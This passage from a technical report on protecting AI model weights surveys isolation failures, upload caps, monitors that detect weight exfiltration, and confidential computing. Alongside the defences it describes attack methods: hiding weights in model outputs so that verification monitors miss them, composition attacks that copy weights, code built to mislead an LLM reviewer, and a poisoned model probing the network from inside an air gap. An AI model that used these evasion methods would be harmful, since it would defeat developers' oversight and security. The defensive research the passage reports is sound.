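Giving credentials a short lifetime protects against someone who finds an old one in a log file or a backup. It does little against an intruder who still controls the machine and can use each new credential the machine requests every hour. Narrowing the scope of the credentials helps even then, because if the job could read only one checkpoint, the intruder can use its credentials to read only that checkpoint.

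### Containers and virtual machines

AI developers and their cloud providers run a lot of unfamiliar code. Researchers write and test new programs, customers run their own programs on rented machines, and some model files contain programs too. PyTorch's traditional file format contains "pickle" data, which Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes as a simple program for rebuilding the stored objects. Loading the file runs the program, and an attacker can add instructions to it. Newer formats largely avoid this by storing only the weights. Hugging Face has called the move away from pickle a shared responsibility, but at the time of Wiz's test it still ran pickle models that its own scanner had marked as dangerous, because many of its users relied on the format.

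Operators usually confine such code in containers. A container gives a program its own files and view of the system, but all the containers on a machine share the host's operating system. A flaw in that operating system, or in a helper program with high privileges, can let a program escape its container and get into others on the same machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system. An intruder who takes over that operating system still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that keeps virtual machines apart, to escape.

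Containers that use NVIDIA's chips generally depend on such a helper, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, and researchers have found serious flaws in it three years in a row. SecurityWeek reported that a flaw found in 2024 let a specially made container reach the host's files, and Wiz estimated that it threatened more than 35 per cent of cloud environments with NVIDIA chips. Researchers later found a way around the fix, according to The Hacker News.

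In July 2025 Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described another flaw in the toolkit. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a program with full privileges on the host, and that program accepted settings from the container it was preparing. With three lines in a container's build file, a malicious customer could take over the host and gain access to the data and models of every other customer on it.

The third flaw, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates to 1 July 2026, lets an attacker change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions through 1.19.0 as affected, so a company that had installed every earlier fix was still running a flawed version. Red Hat rates the attack as difficult but the possible damage as high.

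Wiz advises designers to assume the container has a flaw and to add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. The toolkit's record alone supports this advice, though Wiz sells cloud security and its tests show what an attacker could do rather than how often attackers do it.

Virtual machines also fail if operators neglect them. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, report on tests of 32 clusters from 25 "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The testers broke out of both containers and virtual machines on shared servers using only publicly known flaws, some more than three years old.

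Customers who can afford it can rent whole servers, known as bare metal, so that no other customer's code runs on the same machine. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* rates this as the best isolation for an individual server. Nanos and colleagues report that leading AI developers choose bare metal and generally give the cloud operator at most read-only access to their systems.

### How shared services join compartments

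Suppose a developer divides 1,000 machines into 20 compartments of 50, with no connections between them. An intruder on one machine can then reach at most 50. But if all 20 compartments install software from the same server, an intruder who takes over that server can reach all 1,000.

Wiz's *SAPwned* describes such a path through SAP AI Core, a service where companies train and run models. In early 2024, Wiz researchers signed up as ordinary customers and ran their own code, as the service allowed. A proxy program beside their container blocked nearly all access to SAP's internal network. However, the rules exempted the proxy's own traffic, and the researchers found they could run their code under the proxy's user ID.

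Behind the proxy, several important services required no password. A logging server exposed the keys to its storage. Six shared file systems held code and training data in folders labelled by customer. A service for installing software accepted commands from anyone who could reach it, so the researchers used it to install a program with administrator rights. This gave them control of the cluster and access to the credentials customers had stored there for outside services, such as their own Amazon accounts.

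SAP fixed the first flaw about three weeks after Wiz reported it. Twelve days later, Wiz reported two new flaws that bypassed the fix, and SAP finished its repairs in May. Wiz concludes that better protection for the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. The speed of the second bypass supports this, since a better proxy would still have been the only barrier.

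The installation service was part of the control plane, and customers' code ran on the same cluster. SAP used Kubernetes, a popular system for placing containers on machines. Kubernetes connects the control plane to customers' workloads through shared networks, identities and interfaces. NVIDIA advises providers never to share a Kubernetes control plane between customers who can send it commands, although those customers can often share physical machines. A developer can apply the same rule internally by giving research and production separate control planes, so that an intruder who becomes an administrator of one has no authority over the other.

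Shared services can also carry changes from one compartment to another. Wiz found that code run during the build of one customer's application on Hugging Face could overwrite other customers' stored applications, because they all shared one internal registry. In the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI's agents reached the internet from their sandboxes through the proxy that supplied software packages.

A developer can avoid such paths by running a separate copy of each service in each compartment, though this means more systems to maintain. Where that is impractical, most machines should be able to read from the service but not write to it. They should also check a signature on everything they receive, and the signing key should be stored where the service cannot access it.

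### Fast networks built for trusted users

A tenant on bare metal shares no server with other tenants but may still share a network with them. Accelerators in a training run exchange data so often that ordinary networking would slow them down. They instead use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write a second machine's memory without involving the second machine's processor. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) explains that a machine registers a region of its memory and gives out a key, and anyone who has the key and the address can use that memory with no further check. An intruder who obtains both can copy data at high speed without passing through any of the software that normally controls access.

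Many clusters carry this traffic on InfiniBand, a network technology from supercomputing. Oracle explains that InfiniBand's designers expected many users but not hostile ones. InfiniBand can still separate customers using partitions. Each packet carries a 16-bit key, of which 15 bits identify the partition and one marks the sender as a full or limited member. Two limited members of a partition cannot communicate with each other. Oracle makes each customer's servers full members of that customer's own partition and limited members of the default partition, where they can reach the network's controller but not one another.

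Partitions protect customers only if nobody can change their own membership. Membership depends on the identifying number of each network card, and Oracle found that a customer with full control of a server could change this number and pose as someone else's card. Oracle now records the numbers of all cards and switches while the racks are in the factory, and gives the controller a full plan of which device belongs at which port. If the wrong number appears at a port, the controller disables that port. The card and the switch each check the partition key, and the card accepts only signed firmware, so a customer cannot simply replace the software that does the checking.

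NVIDIA offers cloud providers a preset profile with many similar protections and describes tenants as "cryptographically and logically separated". That description overstates the protection, because InfiniBand keys are access tokens and are not used in cryptographic operations, according to NVIDIA's own security guidelines. They keep out machines that lack the right key but do not encrypt the data, so an intruder who controls a switch could still read it.

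A customer who cannot read other customers' data can still slow their programs by opening too many connections, because each connection uses some of the limited memory on the network card they share. In tests for *MTRDMA* (2026), such an attack cut a victim's performance by 94.5 per cent, and a quota on each customer reduced the loss to 0.08 per cent. The quota runs in ordinary software, and the result assumes that the provider manages the environment in which customers' programs run.

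Server management controllers need a separate network too. These are small computers inside servers that let an operator restart or reinstall a machine remotely, even if its operating system has failed. An intruder who controls one may therefore be able to bypass every safeguard in the operating system. In its guidance on network isolation, NVIDIA advises operators to block all customer traffic to management networks.

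Not every operator does so. Nanos and colleagues found management networks open to customers, missing or misconfigured InfiniBand keys, storage servers that did not enforce permissions, and monitoring dashboards that logged everyone in with full access. Such mistakes let them see information belonging to banks, universities, AI developers and a national intelligence agency. On one cluster, a chain of flaws let them run code in another customer's environment, which they demonstrated using two accounts of their own. The providers had good reason to present these clusters well, since they had lent them for a published rating.

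### The SL5 network and its weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues combine most of these separations in their draft standard. They air-gap a large internal network, so that it has no connection to any outside network, and apply stricter rules to the weight enclaves inside it.

| Compartment | What it holds | Code that may run | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging area | Data from outside, awaiting clearance | Screening tools | Physically separate from internal systems; only cleared data moves on |
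| SL5 network | Research, lower-risk models, experiments | Unreviewed code, but only in confined environments | None to the outside; encrypted links between the developer's own sites |
| Weight enclave | Training, running and studying the protected models | Only code that engineers have tested and signed | A controlled link to the SL5 network; none directly to another enclave |

Thiergart and colleagues describe how a protected model would do AI research under this arrangement. The model runs inside the enclave, because any machine that runs it needs its weights. It sends the code for its experiments over the controlled link to run in a confined environment on the wider network. The code can run before anyone has fully reviewed it, because there are no protected weights there for it to steal. The link caps outgoing data at a level that allows code and text but not a copy of the weights. If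 even the code takes up too much capacity, the model can send a high-level plan for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out.

Code that needs direct access to the weights takes longer to develop, because engineers must test and sign it before it enters the enclave, and nobody may program interactively inside the enclave. This will probably be hardest on interpretability researchers, who often look at a model, form a guess and write a few lines of code to check it. A developer that relaxes the rule for them gives unreviewed code direct access to the weights.

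Screening in the staging area covers prompts, images, code and configuration files as well as training data. Human reviewers examine what the software flags or cannot decide, or a sample of it if there is too much to review. Some attacks may target the screening itself, for example with code that misleads a language model reviewing it. Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to record which version of the detector cleared each item, so they can rescan old data once detection improves.

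The design has major drawbacks. Because the SL5 network has no publicly accessible part, a developer cannot sell access to a model from inside it. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and anything too large for its outgoing link has to travel on encrypted drives. These constraints may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Their task force acknowledges on the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at AI developers does not reach SL5. It also thinks automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5.

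### Stuxnet and the air gap

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had an air gap, and the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, crossed it. According to the security company Symantec, the worm spread through ordinary networks and then reached isolated computers on USB drives and in the project files that engineers use to program industrial controllers. It changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the altered program from the engineers. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010.

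The air gap still made the attack harder. The attackers could not count on steering Stuxnet once it was inside, so they had to study the plant's equipment beforehand and build in everything the worm would need. An air gap would hinder someone stealing a leading AI model even more, because the thief would have to get terabytes out, while the saboteurs only had to get about half a megabyte of code in.

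Some of Stuxnet's components carried valid digital signatures made with keys stolen from two hardware companies in Taiwan. A weight enclave that accepts only its developer's own signature would have rejected them. But it would accept malicious code signed with the developer's stolen key, or code that an intruder had altered on the build machine before it was signed. The build machine and the signing key therefore need as much protection as the enclave.

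Engineers should treat the drives that carry data between enclaves with the same suspicion as the USB drives at Natanz, and screen them just as they screen data from outside. Encrypting a drive stops a thief from reading it if it is lost, but does not protect the receiving machine from malicious files on the drive.

Someone attacking an AI developer's network might also need less preparation than Stuxnet's creators did. If poisoned text gets through the staging area and manipulates a capable model, that model can explore the network for the attacker from inside the air gap and adapt to what it finds.

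### Colonial Pipeline and the office network

On 7 May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which supplied about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast, found a ransom note on a company computer. Criminals had entered the office network with a stolen password for an old remote-access account that had no second login check. The company shut down its entire 5,500-mile pipeline within little more than an hour. Investigators later found no evidence that the intruders had reached the pipeline's control systems, but the pipeline stayed shut for five days and many filling stations ran out of petrol.

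Joseph Blount, the chief executive of Colonial Pipeline, told the US Congress that the company had stopped its pipeline to contain a cyberattack, because it could not rule out the malware spreading to the control systems. CNN reported that the company was also worried it would not know how much to charge customers, because the attack had disabled its billing system. In 2022 the US Transportation Security Administration required major pipeline operators to divide their networks so that a compromise of office systems would not disrupt the pipeline.

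A training cluster can depend on the office network. For example, it might need the company's login service to start a job or a ticketing system to record an approval. Engineers can find these dependencies by cutting the connection at a planned time and seeing what stops. They also need records of everything that crosses the boundary, stored where an intruder in the office network cannot alter them. Without those records, managers may have to halt a training run after an office breach even if the intruder never reached the cluster.

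## Limiting how much data can leave

An intruder who gets through the compartments and reaches the model weights still has to copy them to an outside machine. Emails, passwords and source code can leave in seconds, but the weights of a leading model are far larger than almost anything else a developer needs to send out. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), the AI safety group Redwood Research therefore proposed capping how much data a developer's serving machines can upload. Customers would still receive their answers, but an attacker might be unable to get the weights out even after taking over those machines completely.

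The minimum time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full 2 terabytes | Compressed 4 times | Compressed 14 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 40 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 19 minutes |
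| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 1.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 13 days |

An intruder with a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can steal the model before anyone reads the first alert. Limiting the connection to 1 megabit per second would make the theft take half a year, by which time the developer may have caught the intruder or replaced the model with a better one. That rate is very slow for a data centre, but it allows about 1.8 billion words of plain text a day, so a research group that mainly sends out code, text and results could work within it.

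### How far a thief can compress the weights

A sensible thief will compress the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) notes that existing methods for everyday use shrink models up to four times with little loss of quality. A thief can compress them further, because the compressed file does not have to run quickly and extra training can later repair some of the damage.

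Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, making it about 14 times smaller, though the paper gives the figure as 16. After retraining, the model scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, down from 56.5 before compression. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell much further, from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, when it was made about 10 times smaller, but it had only a twentieth as much retraining. The paper also suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model might be made 160 times smaller. The researchers based that figure on how closely the compressed parameters matched the originals and did not test whether the model still worked.

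These models are small, and a leading model may compress better or worse. A designer should at least assume a factor of four, and a cautious one might plan for 14. For the theft to still take 185 days at a factor of 14, the designer has to lower the cap from 1 megabit per second to about 70 kilobits per second, which allows about 130 million words a day.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress, but this added only 3 to 10 per cent to the compressed size. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. This helps a developer trace a theft but does not slow it. The watermark survived ordinary retraining, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

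### Enforcing the cap

A developer can limit the speed of outgoing data in a firewall's software, but an intruder who gains administrator access to the firewall can raise the limit. A hardware limit is harder to change. For example, if the outgoing line runs through a device that cannot transmit faster than a fixed speed, raising the limit requires going into the building and replacing the device.

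The draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for a hardware cap on a weight enclave's outgoing link. Most other defences against exfiltration depend on somebody noticing it. An alert on unusual traffic, for example, helps only if the software detects the theft and a person cuts the connection in time. The cap still works if the intruder has evaded the software and nobody is watching. The draft also calls for monitoring, but relies on the cap to limit the loss when monitoring fails. Each developer has to set the cap based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

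A device that enforces a cap on outgoing data measures only how much leaves and how fast. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* contrasts such limits with network taps, which usually also collect the content of messages. Because the device only counts bits, it works on encrypted traffic and doesn't need to read anyone's conversations. But it cannot tell a research report from part of a model's weights, so it lets through anything that fits under the cap.

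The cap has to cover every way out. Ten lines limited to 1 megabit per second each give a thief 10 megabits per second in total, and a forgotten backup connection at 1 gigabit per second makes the other limits irrelevant. Developers therefore also need bandwidth accounting, which means recording how much each machine sends to each destination and comparing the totals with what that machine's work should have produced.

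Accounting also allows a daily quota, which can be much tighter than the speed limit because the line has to be fast enough for busy moments. At 1 megabit per second, the line could carry 10.8 gigabytes in a day. If the enclave's work normally produces 1 gigabyte a day, a quota of 2 gigabytes leaves plenty of room and lengthens the time needed to steal 2 terabytes from 185 days to 1,000. The quota needs the same physical protection as the speed limit, or an intruder can reset the counter.

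Restricting outbound data to a list of approved destinations stops a thief from uploading weights to a personal storage account, but not from using an approved service on which the thief also has an account. The list therefore works better as an addition to a cap on outbound data than as a replacement for it.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the outgoing capacity an enclave needs. The enclave can include systems that exchange a lot of data with the model. Developers can also remove the model's written reasoning from its answers before sending them out, or send combined results instead of individual ones. A researcher who wants to know how often a model fails a test needs only a percentage and perhaps a few examples, so the million transcripts can stay inside.

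### One-way gateways

An ordinary connection carries data in both directions, even when it is used only to receive. A machine that downloads an update has to request it and confirm that each part has arrived, and an intruder can hide data in those messages. A one-way gateway, also called a data diode, physically prevents this. It typically has a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and a receiver at the other, with no fibre going back.

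Nuclear plants have used these gateways for years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cybersecurity guidance sorts a plant's computers into levels and lets data flow only outwards from the most protected ones. Engineers elsewhere can then read the plant's temperatures and pressures, but nobody can use the same line to send the plant a command. Some power stations, refineries and water utilities use the gateways the same way.

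Industrial plants that use one-way network links mainly fear sabotage, so their links let data out and block incoming commands. The same setup would let a thief send model weights out. To prevent theft, a developer has to reverse the link, so that code and training data can enter the enclave but nothing can leave through it. Results then need a separate outgoing line with a cap on how much data it can carry. The plants' experience shows that operators can run important systems day to day with one-way links. It is much weaker evidence that the links prevent theft, because the plants' links run in the opposite direction.

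One-way links also make work slower. The sender gets no confirmation that data arrived, so it usually has to send extra in case some is lost, and engineers cannot use the link to log in and fix a problem. The gateway also doesn't check what it lets in, so poisoned data can pass through.

### Large public services

A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for legitimate traffic, which is heavy on a large public service. Suppose a service produces a million tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at about 2 bytes each. It sends out 2 terabytes in under 12 days, so any cap that lets the service run also allows 2 terabytes of stolen weights out in that time. If the thief compresses the weights by a factor of 14, the same cap allows them out in less than a day. Caps therefore suit an internal research enclave much better than a public service.

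A thief could not replace all outgoing data with weights, because customers would receive gibberish and complain. The thief would have to hide the weights inside plausible answers, a technique called steganography. Brown and colleagues estimated how long this might take for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. They assumed that the thief controls 200,000 ordinary-looking accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to them to carry weights.

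| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed weights | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4.5 hours |

The researchers calculated these times from round numbers they chose, and 32-fold compression is more than their tests support without a clear loss of quality. The differences between the rows are more reliable. Images and sound are much larger than text, so a thief can send out far more data in them. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the machines that hold the language model separate from those that produce images and voice, so that the language model's machines send only text.

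### Checking answers for hidden data

A developer can also look for data hidden in a model's answers. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one using random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same model, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same answer. A compromised machine that hides data in an answer has to pick some tokens differently, and rerunning the prompt with the same seed on a trusted machine reveals the difference.

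The comparison is not perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. When two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one the model picks. A thief can hide data among the mismatches caused by rounding, so defenders need to know how much data could fit there.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tested a way to limit how much data a thief could hide in a model's answers, using open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The developer logs every prompt, answer and random seed, and an isolated server rechecks a random sample. Rechecking an answer takes less computation than producing it, because the server can process the whole text in one pass. On the largest model, a thief using only tokens the checker would accept could send less than 0.5 per cent of the information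 they could send otherwise, so the theft would take more than 200 times as long. For a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends out a terabyte a day, the minimum time rises from about one day to more than 200 days.

For the service that generates a million tokens a second, a 200-fold slowdown would lengthen the theft from 12 days to more than six years, or to about five and a half months if the thief compresses the weights 14-fold. These estimates hold only if the thief has no other way out, cannot tamper with the logs or the checking server, and cannot predict which answers the server will check.

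False alarms are a harder problem. The paper gives the rate as below 1 per cent in its abstract and 0.01 per cent in its main text. Even at the lower rate, the service would wrongly flag about 100 of its million tokens a second if it checked them all. Rinberg and colleagues leave each developer to decide how to combine the flags into an alarm.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps a running score rather than reacting to single tokens. The score starts at 1, and each suspicious answer multiplies it by more than 1 and each clean answer by less than 1. A mismatch counts as more suspicious if the two leading tokens were far from tied, since rounding is then an unlikely explanation. The researchers calibrate the multipliers on trusted traffic so that honest answers do not raise the score on average. Ville's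 inequality then guarantees that an honest machine has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching a score of 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for errors in the calibration, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent.

The researchers tested the monitor on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each attack. When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor caught every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed can confine the hidden data to near-ties. The monitor caught all such attacks on two of the models at the highest rate tested, but none on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.03 bits per token.

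At that rate, a service producing a million tokens a second would need about 17 years to leak 2 terabytes, or 14 months with 14-fold compression, even if every answer carried hidden data. Stealing weights through the missed attacks would therefore still be slow. The guarantee against false alarms also requires customers' prompts and the serving software to stay similar to those used in calibration, so a developer that changes either may have to calibrate again.

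Keeping the seed from the attacker helps, but the serving machine normally needs it to choose tokens. Rinberg and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the machine receives each random number only after committing to the previous token. This limits leaks more tightly but adds a step to generating every token.

Thieves can also hide data in how a message is packaged, such as in its timing or padding. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking and process outgoing data to remove room for hidden messages. The paper presents a design and a feasibility assessment, so the device's performance in a working cluster is not yet known.

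### What Anthropic has published

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures that accompanied its model Claude Opus 4. The controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights, and security systems can block traffic that looks like a theft. The company said it hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who had compromised much of its infrastructure would still find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. It also reported that setting any limits had the side benefit of making staff find out what data was leaving and why.

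Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 still lists the controls and says they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It adds a technical block on writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. Neither document gives the transfer rate that the limit allows, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take. The report also says the protections do not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new attack chains. These controls are therefore much weaker than the physical cap in the SL5 draft, which has to hold against a state attacker that nobody has detected.

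Anthropic's view of stronger isolation shifted during 2026. In May, it wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, according to its *Previous goals* (2026), it had built prototype environments to measure how much an air gap would slow its work and planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

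The October update also describes a prototype that checks whether answers from the company's production systems come from a particular set of weights. Its stated purpose is to detect tampering with a model, but the same kind of check can expose hidden data. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both studies on exfiltration. While building the prototype, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which has so far caught one harmless glitch. That shows the system can run at scale, but it is little evidence of how well it would work against a thief.

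### Training across several sites

A cap is hardest to accept for a developer that wants to train one model at several sites, perhaps because no single site has enough power. The sites have to combine their changes to the weights regularly, and one full exchange can be about as large as the model. If the model is 2 terabytes, a line fast enough to complete an exchange every minute would also let a thief copy the whole model in a minute. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, a single exchange would take about half a year.

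The SL5 draft resolves the conflict by keeping the cap, so large transfers must go on encrypted drives. A courier who delivers one 2-terabyte drive a day moves data at an average of 185 megabits per second, but the sites can then combine their work only once a day, whereas training systems normally do so after every step. The draft gives one example of training that might work this way, reinforcement learning, but calls it speculative. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by making many attempts at tasks and receiving scores, so each site could make its own attempts for a day before the next exchange.

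Nobody knows yet how well a leading model would train across sites joined by slow links. If it trains badly, a developer has to build one very large site, accept slower progress, or open a fast link and lose the protection of the cap on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues call for training methods that tolerate slow exchanges between sites.

### Secrets too small for a cap

A cap on the rate of outbound data protects only large files. At 1 megabit per second, an attacker could copy out a 20-gigabyte model in under two days, a 10-kilobyte file of code in less than a tenth of a second, and a 256-bit encryption key in a fraction of a millisecond. Checking answers does not protect small secrets either. On one model, 0.03 bits per token escaped the monitor, and at that rate an attacker could leak the same key in about 8,400 tokens, roughly the length of a long article.

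Research ideas are just as exposed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone can pass on an important insight in a brief conversation or pick it up from a glance at a screen, without sending any data over the network. They recommend compartmentalisation as the main defence, so that few people and systems hold a complete insight.

A thief can also get around the cap on the weights by stealing an encrypted drive that holds them while it is being moved between two sites. Only the key then has to get out, and it is small enough to pass under any practical cap. Developers therefore need to guard encrypted drives almost as closely as unencrypted ones, and to keep the keys where even an intruder inside the enclave cannot read them.

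## Protecting model weights on machines that may be compromised

Encryption reduces guarding terabytes of model weights to guarding a small key, but a machine has to decrypt the weights to use them. Computing on encrypted numbers is possible but far too slow for a large model. The weights therefore sit unencrypted at some point on a machine inside the weight enclave, and an intruder may already control that machine.

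### From storage to the accelerator

The model runs on chips called accelerators, in a server whose ordinary processor, operating system and drivers make up the host. The host fetches the encrypted weights from storage, gets the key from a key service, decrypts the file in its own memory and copies the weights to the accelerator, where they stay while the server runs the model. An intruder with full control of an ordinary host can take the key and read the weights at every step after decryption.

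Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data in use unreadable to the software that runs the host machine. The serving program runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's accelerators extend the protection by agreeing on another key with the confidential virtual machine and using it to encrypt the link between them.

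| Where the weights are | Who holds the key | What an intruder on an ordinary host can read | What an intruder on a confidential-computing host can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | The key service | An encrypted file | An encrypted file |
| The host's memory | The host or, with confidential computing, the processor and the confidential virtual machine | All the weights and the file's key | Encrypted memory |
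| The link to the accelerator | Nobody or, with confidential computing, the virtual machine and the accelerator | All the weights | Encrypted traffic |
| The accelerator's memory | Nobody, since the weights are unencrypted | All the weights | Nothing, while the chip's access controls hold |
| Links between accelerators in one protected group | Nobody or, with confidential computing, the accelerators | Whatever crosses them | Encrypted traffic |
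| The network between racks | Nobody, unless the developer adds encryption | Whatever crosses it | Whatever crosses it |

The accelerator's memory is a weak point even with confidential computing. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, explain that NVIDIA's chips control who may read this memory but do not encrypt it, because decrypting the weights for every calculation would be too slow. They cite studies estimating that confidential computing adds roughly 10 to 20 per cent to delay. They also note that the protection covers at most one rack, so a model spread over several racks needs separate encryption between them.

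Confidential computing protects the virtual machine from the software underneath it, but an intruder who breaks into the serving program itself, perhaps through a malformed request, is already inside the virtual machine and can read whatever that program can read. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would therefore keep the key out of the virtual machine too. The weights would stay encrypted until they reached the accelerator. The accelerator would block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt any output before restoring that access. Accelerators would also check one another's identity directly, without relying on the host, and encrypt everything they exchange.

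### Releasing the key only to approved machines

The key service needs a way to tell a healthy machine from one running an intruder's software. It can use attestation, which is cryptographic proof by a machine of what it is and what software it is running. The exchange normally goes like this:

1. As the machine starts, it computes a short fingerprint, called a measurement, of each piece of software before running it.
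2. The key service sends the machine a new random number.
3. The machine replies with its measurements, the random number and a public key. A key built into the chip signs the whole reply.
4. The key service checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it just sent, and compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' key so that only this machine can decrypt it.

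The random number stops an intruder from reusing a reply recorded from a healthy machine. Google's Private AI Compute service likewise brings model servers into use only after their attestation succeeds.

Anyone who can edit the list of approved software can obtain the weights without breaking any cryptography. An intruder in the control plane could add a malicious program to the list and wait for the key service to release the key to it. The list therefore needs at least as much protection as the key, and a single compromise of the list could affect every machine that depends on it.

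Attestation also does not detect flaws in approved software. If an intruder uses such a flaw to take over a running program, the measurements from start-up still match the expected values. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous attestation with tamper-evident logs. This would catch a changed program file but not necessarily an intruder who works entirely within a program's memory.

### Permitted operations in a harmful order

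The SL5 draft extends its signed-code rule for enclaves to every program on an accelerator, including the small routines that multiply matrices. An intruder on the host would then be unable to load a program that copies the weights out.

An intruder may be able to copy a model's weights using only operations that the accelerator has to allow. Running a model consists largely of multiplying tables of weights by lists of numbers. If a list contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, the result is an exact copy of one column of the table. An intruder who can choose the lists and read the results can therefore copy a table with 10,000 columns in 10,000 multiplications.

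Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. They describe two possible remedies. The accelerator's firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the developer also does not have to trust the host's processor. Alternatively, engineers could merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that these cannot reveal weights, alone or in combination. A developer could do this without waiting for a chip maker, but it would complicate the developer's software. Their draft does not establish whether either remedy is practical for training, serving and interpretability. Interpretability is again probably the hardest case, because researchers need to see the intermediate results that the remedies are meant to hide.

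The draft identifies other gaps in what developers can buy. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on the confidential-computing features of the host's processor, so a break in Intel's or AMD's protection can undo NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes physical attacks, whereas the draft calls for tamper protection wherever the weights exist unencrypted, possibly including circuits that erase secrets when they detect an intrusion. Such features take years to design into a chip, so Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to approach the manufacturers now.

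### Two people and three shares

A corrupt employee with valid permissions passes every check on a machine, so the draft requires two people to authorise sensitive operations. Each organisation decides which operations are sensitive, though the draft emphasises those involving protected models and their keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must belong to the most thoroughly vetted of five staff tiers. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in the rooms that hold the hardware. The US government catalogue that the draft builds on suggests rotating these duties to reduce the risk of collusion.

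A developer can use software to require two approvals, but an intruder who controls that software can supply both. Splitting the key avoids this because no single person or server has enough information to reconstruct it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979.

Suppose the key is 7, and that arithmetic wraps round at 11, as hours on a clock wrap round at 12. The developer picks a random number, here 3, and gives shares to three custodians:

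| Custodian | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 + 3 | 10 |
| Ben | 7 + 3 + 3 = 13 | 2 |
| Chloe | 7 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 16 | 5 |

Any two custodians can recover the key, even if the third loses their share. Ben's share minus Ana's is −8, which wraps round to 3, the random number. Subtracting 3 from Ana's share gives the key, 7. Ben and Chloe can do the same, and so can Ana and Chloe, whose shares differ by twice the random number. Ana alone learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key from 0 to 10 there is a random number that would have given her a share of 10. A real key can have 78 digits, but the method is the same.

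The machine that combines the shares ends up with the whole key, so an intruder there can steal it even if the custodians guarded their shares carefully. That machine should have to pass attestation before any custodian sends it a share. Waking two people whenever one of thousands of servers restarts would also be impractical. A sensible division is to let attestation govern routine loading and require people only for exporting a copy, restoring the key from backup, or adding a program to the approved list.

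### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-documented large service built on these ideas handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone. *Private Cloud Compute* describes the design, which Apple introduced in 2024. Apple built it to protect users' requests, not model weights. The user's device acts as the key service, encrypting each request so that only servers that have passed attestation can read it.

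Apple assumed that a sophisticated attacker might take over a node, even by physical means, so most of the design aims to limit what that attacker would gain.

A node deletes each request after answering it. It also generates new random encryption keys for its data storage at every restart, which makes anything left there unreadable. An intruder who controls a node can read the requests it handles during that time but finds no archive of earlier ones.

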